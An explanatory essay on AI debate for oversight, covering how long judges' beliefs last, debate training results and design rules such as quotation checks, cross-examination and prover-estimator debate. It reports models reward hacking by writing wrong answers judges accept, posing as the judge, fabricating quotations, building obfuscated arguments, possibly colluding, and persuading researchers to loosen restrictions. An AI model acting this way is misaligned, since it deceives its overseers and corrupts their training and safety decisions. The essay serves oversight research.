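In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using debate to train a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. A weaker Gemini model then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. It judged each debate eight times, and the average verdict set the reward, so if six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, Alice received 0.75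 and Bob 0.25. Training never changed the judge, so the debates left it with no new belief that could fade later.

When the judge saw only Alice's solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob's critiques, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better as training went on. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was rewarded for answers that were actually correct, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

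Debate worked this well only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The judge made that mistake when giving its verdict, so a study of how long belief changes last would not have found it.

The same goes for human judges and for a model trained to predict their verdicts. The model will learn what people say when a debate ends, even if they would answer differently a month later.

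This also means that fading can't repair a bad label. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that endorsing a wrong solution does more damage than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out over training and worries about systematic ones, such as errors that debaters cause by exploiting people's biases. Its research agenda adds that judges may be systematically wrong about particular topics and lists the design of human judging as an open problem. What matters for labels, then, is how accurate judges are when they give them and whether their errors are systematic.

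### Decisions that people must stand by

Lasting belief matters for decisions that people can reverse and have to keep defending. Suppose a debate persuades managers that an AI system hides flaws in its code, and they ban it from a project. Every week, someone complains that the ban is slowing the work down. If the managers' belief has faded, they may lift the ban even though they have learned nothing new about the system. How long belief lasts hardly matters when a decision is irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights after a debate, for example, it can't take them back when the judges change their minds.

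Under UK AISI's plan, developers would act on some verdicts quickly. A version of the model would check each finished research paper by debating it several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every time. But they might then build on that paper for months, and would need to stay convinced by it.

There is little evidence about decisions that people face more than once. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI system raised donations on the day but had no detectable effect when people faced the same choice again about four and a half months later.

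A simple model shows when fading would reverse a verdict. Let b(t) be how strongly a judge believes the true answer at time t, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let b₀ be the judge's prior belief. Then

b(t) = b₀ + r(t) × shift,

where the shift is the immediate change in belief and r(t) is retention. The judge picks the true answer when b(t) is above 50. The table uses the retention figures from the earlier invented example, which were 40% for true conclusions and 25% for false ones after a month.

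| Argument for | Prior belief | Right after the debate | A month later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 40 | 60 | 48 | The right verdict is lost |
| The false answer | 60 | 45 | 56 | The error is undone |
| The true answer | 50 | 65 | 56 | The right verdict survives |
| The false answer | 50 | 35 | 46 | The error survives |

A judge who starts at 50 never crosses back, because the belief drifts towards 50 without passing it. A judge who starts on the other side of 50 crosses back once retention falls below the distance from the prior belief to 50 divided by the size of the shift. This threshold is 10/20, or 50%, for the judge who went from 40 to 60, and 10/15, or 67%, for the judge who went from 60 to 45. If the two effects have constant half-lives of 23 and 15 days, as in the invented example, the right verdict reverses after 23 days and the wrong one after about nine.

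The judge who started at 40 needs to retain 50% of the change in belief, and measured retention rates fall on both sides of that figure. After a month or two, that judge would still be at about 60 if the belief lasted as well as the changes in conspiracy beliefs, at 51 if it lasted as well as the psychology corrections, and at 47 or 48 if it lasted only as well as the changes in British political attitudes. Whether the right verdict survives therefore depends on which study is the best guide. All of these retention rates come from conversations with a single AI system.

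### Going back to a poor guess

In this model, fading returns people to their prior belief. That helps when the prior belief was informative, as for the judge who started at 60. But debate is meant for questions where people's own beliefs are a poor guide.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on questions of this kind, using ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). Human judges picked the right answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. If they all later went back to their first answers, they would do worse than a coin toss. The 41.3% partly reflects the design, because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, so it doesn't show how badly people would do otherwise.

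If the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment had returned to their first answers, their accuracy would have fallen by about 7 percentage points after debates and risen by about 7 after consultancies. Fading undoes a session's effect, whether helpful or harmful, so the more a debate improves accuracy, the more accuracy judges can lose afterward.

In the model, judges who start unsure keep their verdict but lose confidence in it. That could matter if people act only on confident verdicts, which would be a sensible rule. In Carro and colleagues' combined human debate data, 61% of all judgments after debates were right, compared with 74% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. If someone applied the same threshold again a month later, many right verdicts might fall below it, even though the judges still leaned the right way.

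### What would change the result

The most important assumption is that people drift back to where they started. They might drift somewhere else. Let m be the belief they drift towards and b₁ their belief right after the debate. The model becomes

b(t) = m + r(t) × (b₁ − m),

which is the same as before if m is the prior belief. But suppose that a judge forgets the arguments and remembers only that the question was disputed, so that m is 50. With the same retention figures, the judge who went from 40 to 60 is then at 54 after a month and keeps the right verdict. The judge who went from 60 to 45 is at 49 and keeps the wrong one. Both results are the opposite of those in the table.

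If later reading pulls people towards the truth, m might be 80, and the two judges would end up at 72 and 71. In these examples, the level that beliefs move towards matters more than how fast they move, but retention studies mostly measure the speed.

The model also measures belief in percentage points rather than log-odds. This choice makes little difference near the middle of the scale but a lot near the ends. The judge in the debate about Pashkov went from 50% to 99%. If 40% of that change remained, the judge would be at 70% measured in points, but at 86% measured in log-odds. No study of debate has tested which measure better describes how people's belief changes fade.

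Another assumption of the simple model is that everyone's shift in belief fades by the same proportion. Suppose instead that four in ten judges keep the whole shift and the rest keep none of it. Of the judges who went from 40 to 60, four in ten would then keep the right verdict, whereas in the simple model they would all lose it. Judges who started at 50 would do worse than in the simple model, because six in ten would return to 50 and have to guess instead of still leaning towards the truth.

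Finally, acting on a verdict might help the belief last. Managers who spend months defending a ban have to repeat the reasons for it, while participants in a persuasion study usually have no reason to think about the subject again. But the managers will also hear more objections, so their belief could last for a longer or shorter time than in the studies.

### The judge's next case

When a judge goes on to other debates, lasting belief can be a problem and fading can help. Holland and colleagues worry that a debater could win honestly while nudging the judge on some other matter. Suppose a judge hears one debate a day, and each one shifts a background belief by half a point in the same direction. With a half-life of 23 days, about 97% of the accumulated shift survives from one day to the next, and the total levels off at

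0.5 / (1 − 2^(−1/23)) ≈ 17 points.

Fading limits the total belief change from repeated nudges, but that limit is more than 30 times the size of a single nudge. This assumes that the nudges add up, which nobody has tested. With a half-life of weeks, little of the change fades before a debate held an hour later.

Carro and colleagues tested whether the effect of a debate spreads to related questions. For example, a judge who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, then answer a question about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges were right 58.4% of the time on these related questions, nearly the same as the 57.6% for judges who answered the debated question.

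The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be around 14 points in either direction. The debaters also had instructions to keep to a consistent view of the general topic, which would have helped the effect carry over. If a debate left judges with a false view of the topic, that view might carry over too.

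The researchers showed each of these judges only one debate, to prevent one debate from affecting the next. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment averaged about 13 sessions each, which is closer to how a working judge would operate. A fair test of carry-over would randomize the order of sessions and check whether a misleading session makes the next verdict worse.

Habits, as well as beliefs, may carry over. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. The chatbot searched the web and argued for the right answer. People then judged new items without the chatbot.

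With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They got worse at recognising fakes, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. One participant wrote at the end, "I was fairly passive in this process." If debate judges' unaided accuracy fell in the same way, a developer who looked only at their verdicts after debates would not notice.

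The study doesn't show that the chatbot caused the decline. No group did the same tasks without AI, so people may have become tired or bored. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant, so much of the problem may have worn off between sessions. The sample was also small. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, and there were only 49 news items.

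The study also differed from debate. The researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so people had good reason to rely on it. A debate judge knows that one of the two debaters is defending a wrong answer, and can't go along with both. People did worse on fakes when the chatbot played devil's advocate, but that result comes from only six cases, so it is weak evidence against debate.

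Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did include people who had no AI help. In one experiment, 585 Americans solved fraction problems, and about half of the participants had GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. People who had had GPT-5 got 71% of those problems right, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, with 57% for the AI group and 74% for the others, but its exclusion rules probably removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.

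This is better evidence that AI help can make people worse at the next problem, though the problems were all fractions and the test came within minutes. The effect may also depend on how people use the help. Those who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers scored 65% on the last problems, while those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If asking for answers rather than hints did cause the lower scores, judges who work through the arguments should lose less skill than those who only look for the winner.

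*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that researchers need separate comparisons for whether AI corrects a belief, whether people then do better on new claims, and how performance changes over time. It cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI help, in which the detection rate for precancerous growths was 28.4% before clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed over the same period. Still, a judge could remember last month's verdict perfectly and have become worse at judging new cases, and measuring only retention would not reveal the decline.

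### Asking for a second verdict

A judge who gives a different verdict a month later may have been right the first time. In the model, the judge who goes from 40 to 60 and the judge who goes from 60 to 45 both change their minds, but only one had made a mistake.

The amount of fading might be more informative than the verdict. No experiment has established that belief in false conclusions fades faster than belief in true ones, but if it does, developers could wait a month and measure how much of the shift remains. In the invented example, 4.8 of the original 12 points remain after a month if the conclusion is true and 3.0 if it is false. If those figures were right, a developer who doesn't know whether a conclusion is true could ask n judges again and treat it as true if more than 3.9 points remain on average.

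Either way, the expected average is only 0.9 points from that cut-off. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the average of n ratings has a standard error of 20/√n. For the developer to be wrong only 5% of the time, 0.9 points must equal 1.645 standard errors, which gives

n = (1.645 × 20 / 0.9)² ≈ 1,340.

That is the number of returning judges needed for a single question. With fewer judges, the method does much worse.

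| Judges who return | Chance of getting the answer wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 16% |
| 1,340 | 5% |

If each debate took 11 minutes, as in the COVID-19 experiment, 1,340 judges would spend about 245 hours on the debates alone. Larger shifts would require fewer judges. With a 36-point shift and a standard deviation of 30 points, about 330 would be enough.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the developer already knows the two retention rates and those rates are the same for every question. If retention instead varied from question to question, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around the averages of 40% and 25%, the developer would be wrong roughly 23% of the time, no matter how many judges came back.

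A second verdict is more useful when the judge has learned something since the first. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people shop for products with particular features, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot answered their questions, and they decided whether to buy and rated its service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

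Buyers rated two chatbots about equally straight after the conversation, but not once they knew what they had bought. The chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation fell from an average score of 3.74 to 2.65, and its regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64%. The chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23%.

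The second rating followed within the same session, so people changed their minds because they found out what they had bought. Some debates could get a similar check. After a debate about whether a program works, for example, someone can run it and ask the judge again. But it may take years to find out whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and until then a second verdict would mostly measure how much the judge remembers.

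## How could a debate scheme allow for beliefs that fade or persist?

A developer can change when judges give their verdicts, what judges hear, or whether the judges are people. There are no follow-up studies of debate judges, so most ideas about timing are inferred from persuasion research. Researchers have tried more of the rules about what judges hear, but they were trying to make verdicts accurate and weren't studying whether the beliefs would last.

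| Design choice | Evidence from debates |
|---|---|
| Record the verdict and reasons at once | Common in experiments, but no test of whether the record helps later |
| Ask for a second verdict after a delay | None |
| Let judges reread the transcript | None with returning judges |
| Use fresh judges for each case | Some experiments do this, without comparing it with reusing judges |
| Require checkable quotations | Part of several successful experiments |
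| Limit length | Tried in training with an AI judge |
| Allow cross-examination | Tried informally with people |
| Give judges known answers on some cases | Used, but without a comparison group |
| Correct judges after a false argument | None; tested only after one-sided conversations |
| Ask one debater for probabilities (prover-estimator debate) | A mathematical proof, and a small training experiment that failed |

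### Choosing when to judge

The easiest precaution is to record the verdict, the judge's confidence and the reasons as soon as the debate ends. Managers who have forgotten why they banned an AI system can then look it up. Developers can also use the recorded confidence to filter out verdicts the judge was unsure of. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts in which human judges were less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and judges had got 94% of those right. A filter like this needs the original figure, because the judge's confidence may have dropped by the time anyone asks again.

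A written reason preserves mistakes as well as insights, and a judge who rereads it may defend an answer they would otherwise have dropped. Judges can also decide too soon. In a third of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching answers, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Requiring another round after every change of mind might prevent some of these errors. Their scoring discouraged extra rounds by deducting 0.05 points for each. A judge who was right gained 0.08 points by going from 90% to 95% sure, but only 0.04 by going from 95% to 98%, which was less than the deduction, so there was little reason to continue once the answer seemed clear.

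A second verdict some weeks later would give the effect of a confident tone time to wear off, but it would also give the judge time to forget the evidence. Using the amount of fading to tell true conclusions from false ones could take over a thousand judges per question. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect helps at all, given that slower judging produces less training data. It notes that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases. If so, any extra time should go to the cases in between.

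If judges have to decide long after a debate, they could reread the transcript first. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people who only read finished debates were as accurate as people who could question the debaters along the way, which suggests that a transcript contains most of what a judge needs. Those transcripts had at most 900 words and took about four minutes to read, but a debate about a research project could be far longer. Rereading also exposes judges again to whatever misled them the first time, and repetition can make a false claim more believable. A developer could ask for the judge's belief before and after rereading, which would help to show whether forgetting had caused any change.

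Using fresh judges for each case would stop one debate from affecting the next. Michael and colleagues did this in a limited way, letting each person judge only one question about any story, because an earlier debate might have given away part of the plot. But good judges are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that people they recruited online judged poorly, partly through inattention. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated physics questions would still be hard for them. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21. Replacing judges after one case would waste most of the effort spent selecting and training them.

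A compromise would be to keep experienced judges but never give them two debates on related topics. This would not fully address Holland and colleagues' worry that a debater could slip in a nudge about any subject, including one unrelated to the debate.

### Controlling what judges hear

Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues had software mark the quotations that matched the story, and they told judges to trust only those. Debaters do invent quotations when it helps them win. In one of the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. The critic learned to routinely make up direct quotes and easily swayed the judge.

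Checkable quotations might also help with fading, because a judge who has forgotten the argument can go back to the source. But a debater can still quote selectively, and an honest debater can still choose quotations badly. The most common reason for wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. Debaters also need a trusted source to quote from. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in mathematics or physics might need simulators or experimental data instead, and some of what a model has learned may be hard to cite.

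Limiting length reduces the advantage of saying more, which matters because AI persuaders that made fewer claims also changed fewer minds. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques, with a penalty that grew the further a critique ran over. At 150 words, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though the accuracy of Alice's solutions held steady. However, some flaws take more than 150 words to explain. A short debate should also leave the judge with less to forget, but this is a guess.

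Very short statements can also leave terms ambiguous, a problem that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, ran into at OpenAI in 2019. Their debaters had 250 characters for each argument, too few to define unfamiliar terms precisely, and dishonest debaters took advantage of this. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, the second group does contain two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second group contains only 7. The debater can switch meanings depending on which part the opponent attacks.

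The proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from when it wrote the ambiguous statement. The copy hasn't seen the later moves, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. If its answers agree on one meaning, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. If they conflict, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The opponent can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show, so the exchange takes up little of the judge's attention. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from the class PSPACE to NEXP, which is believed to be larger.

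A developer can restore an AI system to an earlier state, but nobody can do this with a person. Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes to use with human debaters. Either the debaters go back and replay the debate when an answer surprises the opponent, or a teammate who has seen only the earlier part answers the question. They had not tried the second. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they were mostly testing among themselves and had stopped making statistical comparisons. Michael and colleagues' later experiment didn't use cross-examination, and UK AISI lists replicating its benefit with people as an open problem. A debater might also evade the questions. Barnes and colleagues hope evasion will backfire, because a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't rely on it later.

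Developers could also include some debates on questions with known answers and tell judges afterwards whether they were right. Feedback taught people how far to trust an AI adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Regular test cases would also show whether a judge's skill was declining. Michael and colleagues revealed the right answer after every debate so that judges could adjust their strategy, but they had no comparison group without feedback. They also point out that the answers may not be available in real use. Test cases must be checkable, so a debater that can recognise them might be honest on those and mislead on the rest. Keeping the test cases secret until after the verdict would help only if they looked like the other cases.

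Correcting judges who have heard a false argument has the same limitation, since someone must first find out that it was false. The conspiracy experiments suggest that correction is worth doing but doesn't fully make up for hearing the false argument. If a developer learns months later that a verdict was wrong, it could use a record of who judged the case to find whom to tell. It would also have to find the bad label in the training data and deal with what the model learned from it.

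### Flaws that nobody can find

All these rules assume that an honest debater can point to the flaw in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose few mistakes are so well hidden that neither debater can find any.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into four ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into four, and they repeat the process. If each range is equally likely to contain the factor, Bob has a 1 in 1,024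 chance of picking the right range in all five of the first five rounds. In the earlier debate about counting primes, he could win because he knew which half was wrong.

Bob could point to the test, but Alice can say that the proof behind it must contain a mistake that she can't find either. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, because Bob could probably convince the judge that his proof is much easier to check than Alice's. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and as far as they could tell, these arguments were indistinguishable from honest ones. Their method starts with a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each part in the same way. Eventually the debater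 is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

A judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Spot checks wouldn't help much either. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance.

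Waiting alone doesn't help either, though this is an untested inference. An honest debater who can't find the flaw during the debate still can't find it a month later, and a judge who rereads the transcript sees the same 1,000 plausible steps. If the judge's belief fades, the judge only moves back towards a poor guess, and a belief formed by studying the argument carefully may not fade much. Waiting helps only if it brings something new, such as a faster way to check the steps or a chance to see what happens when people act on the conclusion.

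### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the parts instead of saying which is false. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. That part becomes the next claim, and the process repeats until a part is small enough for a person to judge. Alice's reward grows the further off Bob's probabilities are, but only if she has the direction right.

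In the example with the enormous number, Bob can say that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor and that each has a 25% chance of containing it. He can then call each of Alice's statements probably true while being sure that her overall claim is false. After five rounds, he gives the last statement a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. The judge will nearly always find that it is true, which would have lost Bob the debate under the old rules but now matches his estimate. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she gains nothing by saying that his estimate is too high or too low.

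A drawback is that Bob can also defeat some sound arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their parts. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of these favourable studies to remove the majority, so a 1 in 4 chance of error in each could be enough to change the conclusion, and ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1 in 100 chance of error in each could be enough, so ρ is 100.

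Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument whose parts she can all answer earns an average of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

on a scale from −1 to 1. If her answers are often wrong, a good enough Bob can hold her average below this, even when her argument is obfuscated or unstable. A true answer with only unstable arguments behind it loses, which they consider the safer mistake. An earlier version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and fixed in the July 2026 version.

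With three levels, the guaranteed reward is only 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ = 10. Bob has to be accurate enough to detect differences that small, and the bound on his computing grows with the square of the accuracy he needs. The bound also grows eightfold with each part Alice adds to her breakdown, so she can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

It is uncertain whether models can learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, the debates were shallow,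 and the experiment never got as far as testing obfuscated arguments. UK AISI has called for a trial with human participants.

If the method works, the final judge has to assess only one small claim and doesn't need to keep a long argument in mind. But someone who has to defend the conclusion months later will have no full argument to remember, only that the conclusion passed the debate.

### Judges with no memory

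An AI judge can start every case without any memory of the last one, so a debater can't build up the judge's belief in a claim over several debates. AI judges are also fast, and Kenton and colleagues argue that human judging is impractical for tasks in which a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They expect each generation of models to judge the training of the next, while people write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

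However, a judge that forgets every case also can't learn from being fooled. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, she began inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. A person who had seen the trick a hundred times would probably have become suspicious, but the AI judge remembered none of the earlier cases. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training will find the weaknesses of any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something such as an opposing debater prevents it.

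Replacing people also removes an independent check. Elasky and colleagues always took the judge and the critic from the same family of models, and note that the two may make the same mistakes. Two debaters that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and the rules of debate can't prevent this because they rely on both sides wanting to win. UK AISI's plan depends on the simulated judge reflecting what good human judges would say, so building and checking it still requires human verdicts. AI systems should probably judge most cases while people judge a random sample, with the precautions about timing applying to the sample and to the audits.

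### If training needs only the label

Developers collect labels immediately, and in Kenton and colleagues' approach they keep only Alice's first answer once training is over. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on making verdicts accurate when they are given, rather than on making beliefs last.

But people still have to decide whether to trust the trained system and what to do with its results. UK AISI's plan includes a copy of the model that advises researchers directly. The plan lists dangers including that the model could persuade researchers to give it more freedom, or that they could come to rely on it too much. A researcher who talks to the model on Monday may vote on its permissions on Friday, so the risk here is a belief that lasts too long, and collecting labels quickly doesn't reduce it. The developer could require a second person, who hasn't talked to the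 model, to read the transcript and check its sources before anyone loosens a restriction. Nobody has tested this rule, and it would fail against an obfuscated argument, which could convince the second reader as easily as the first.
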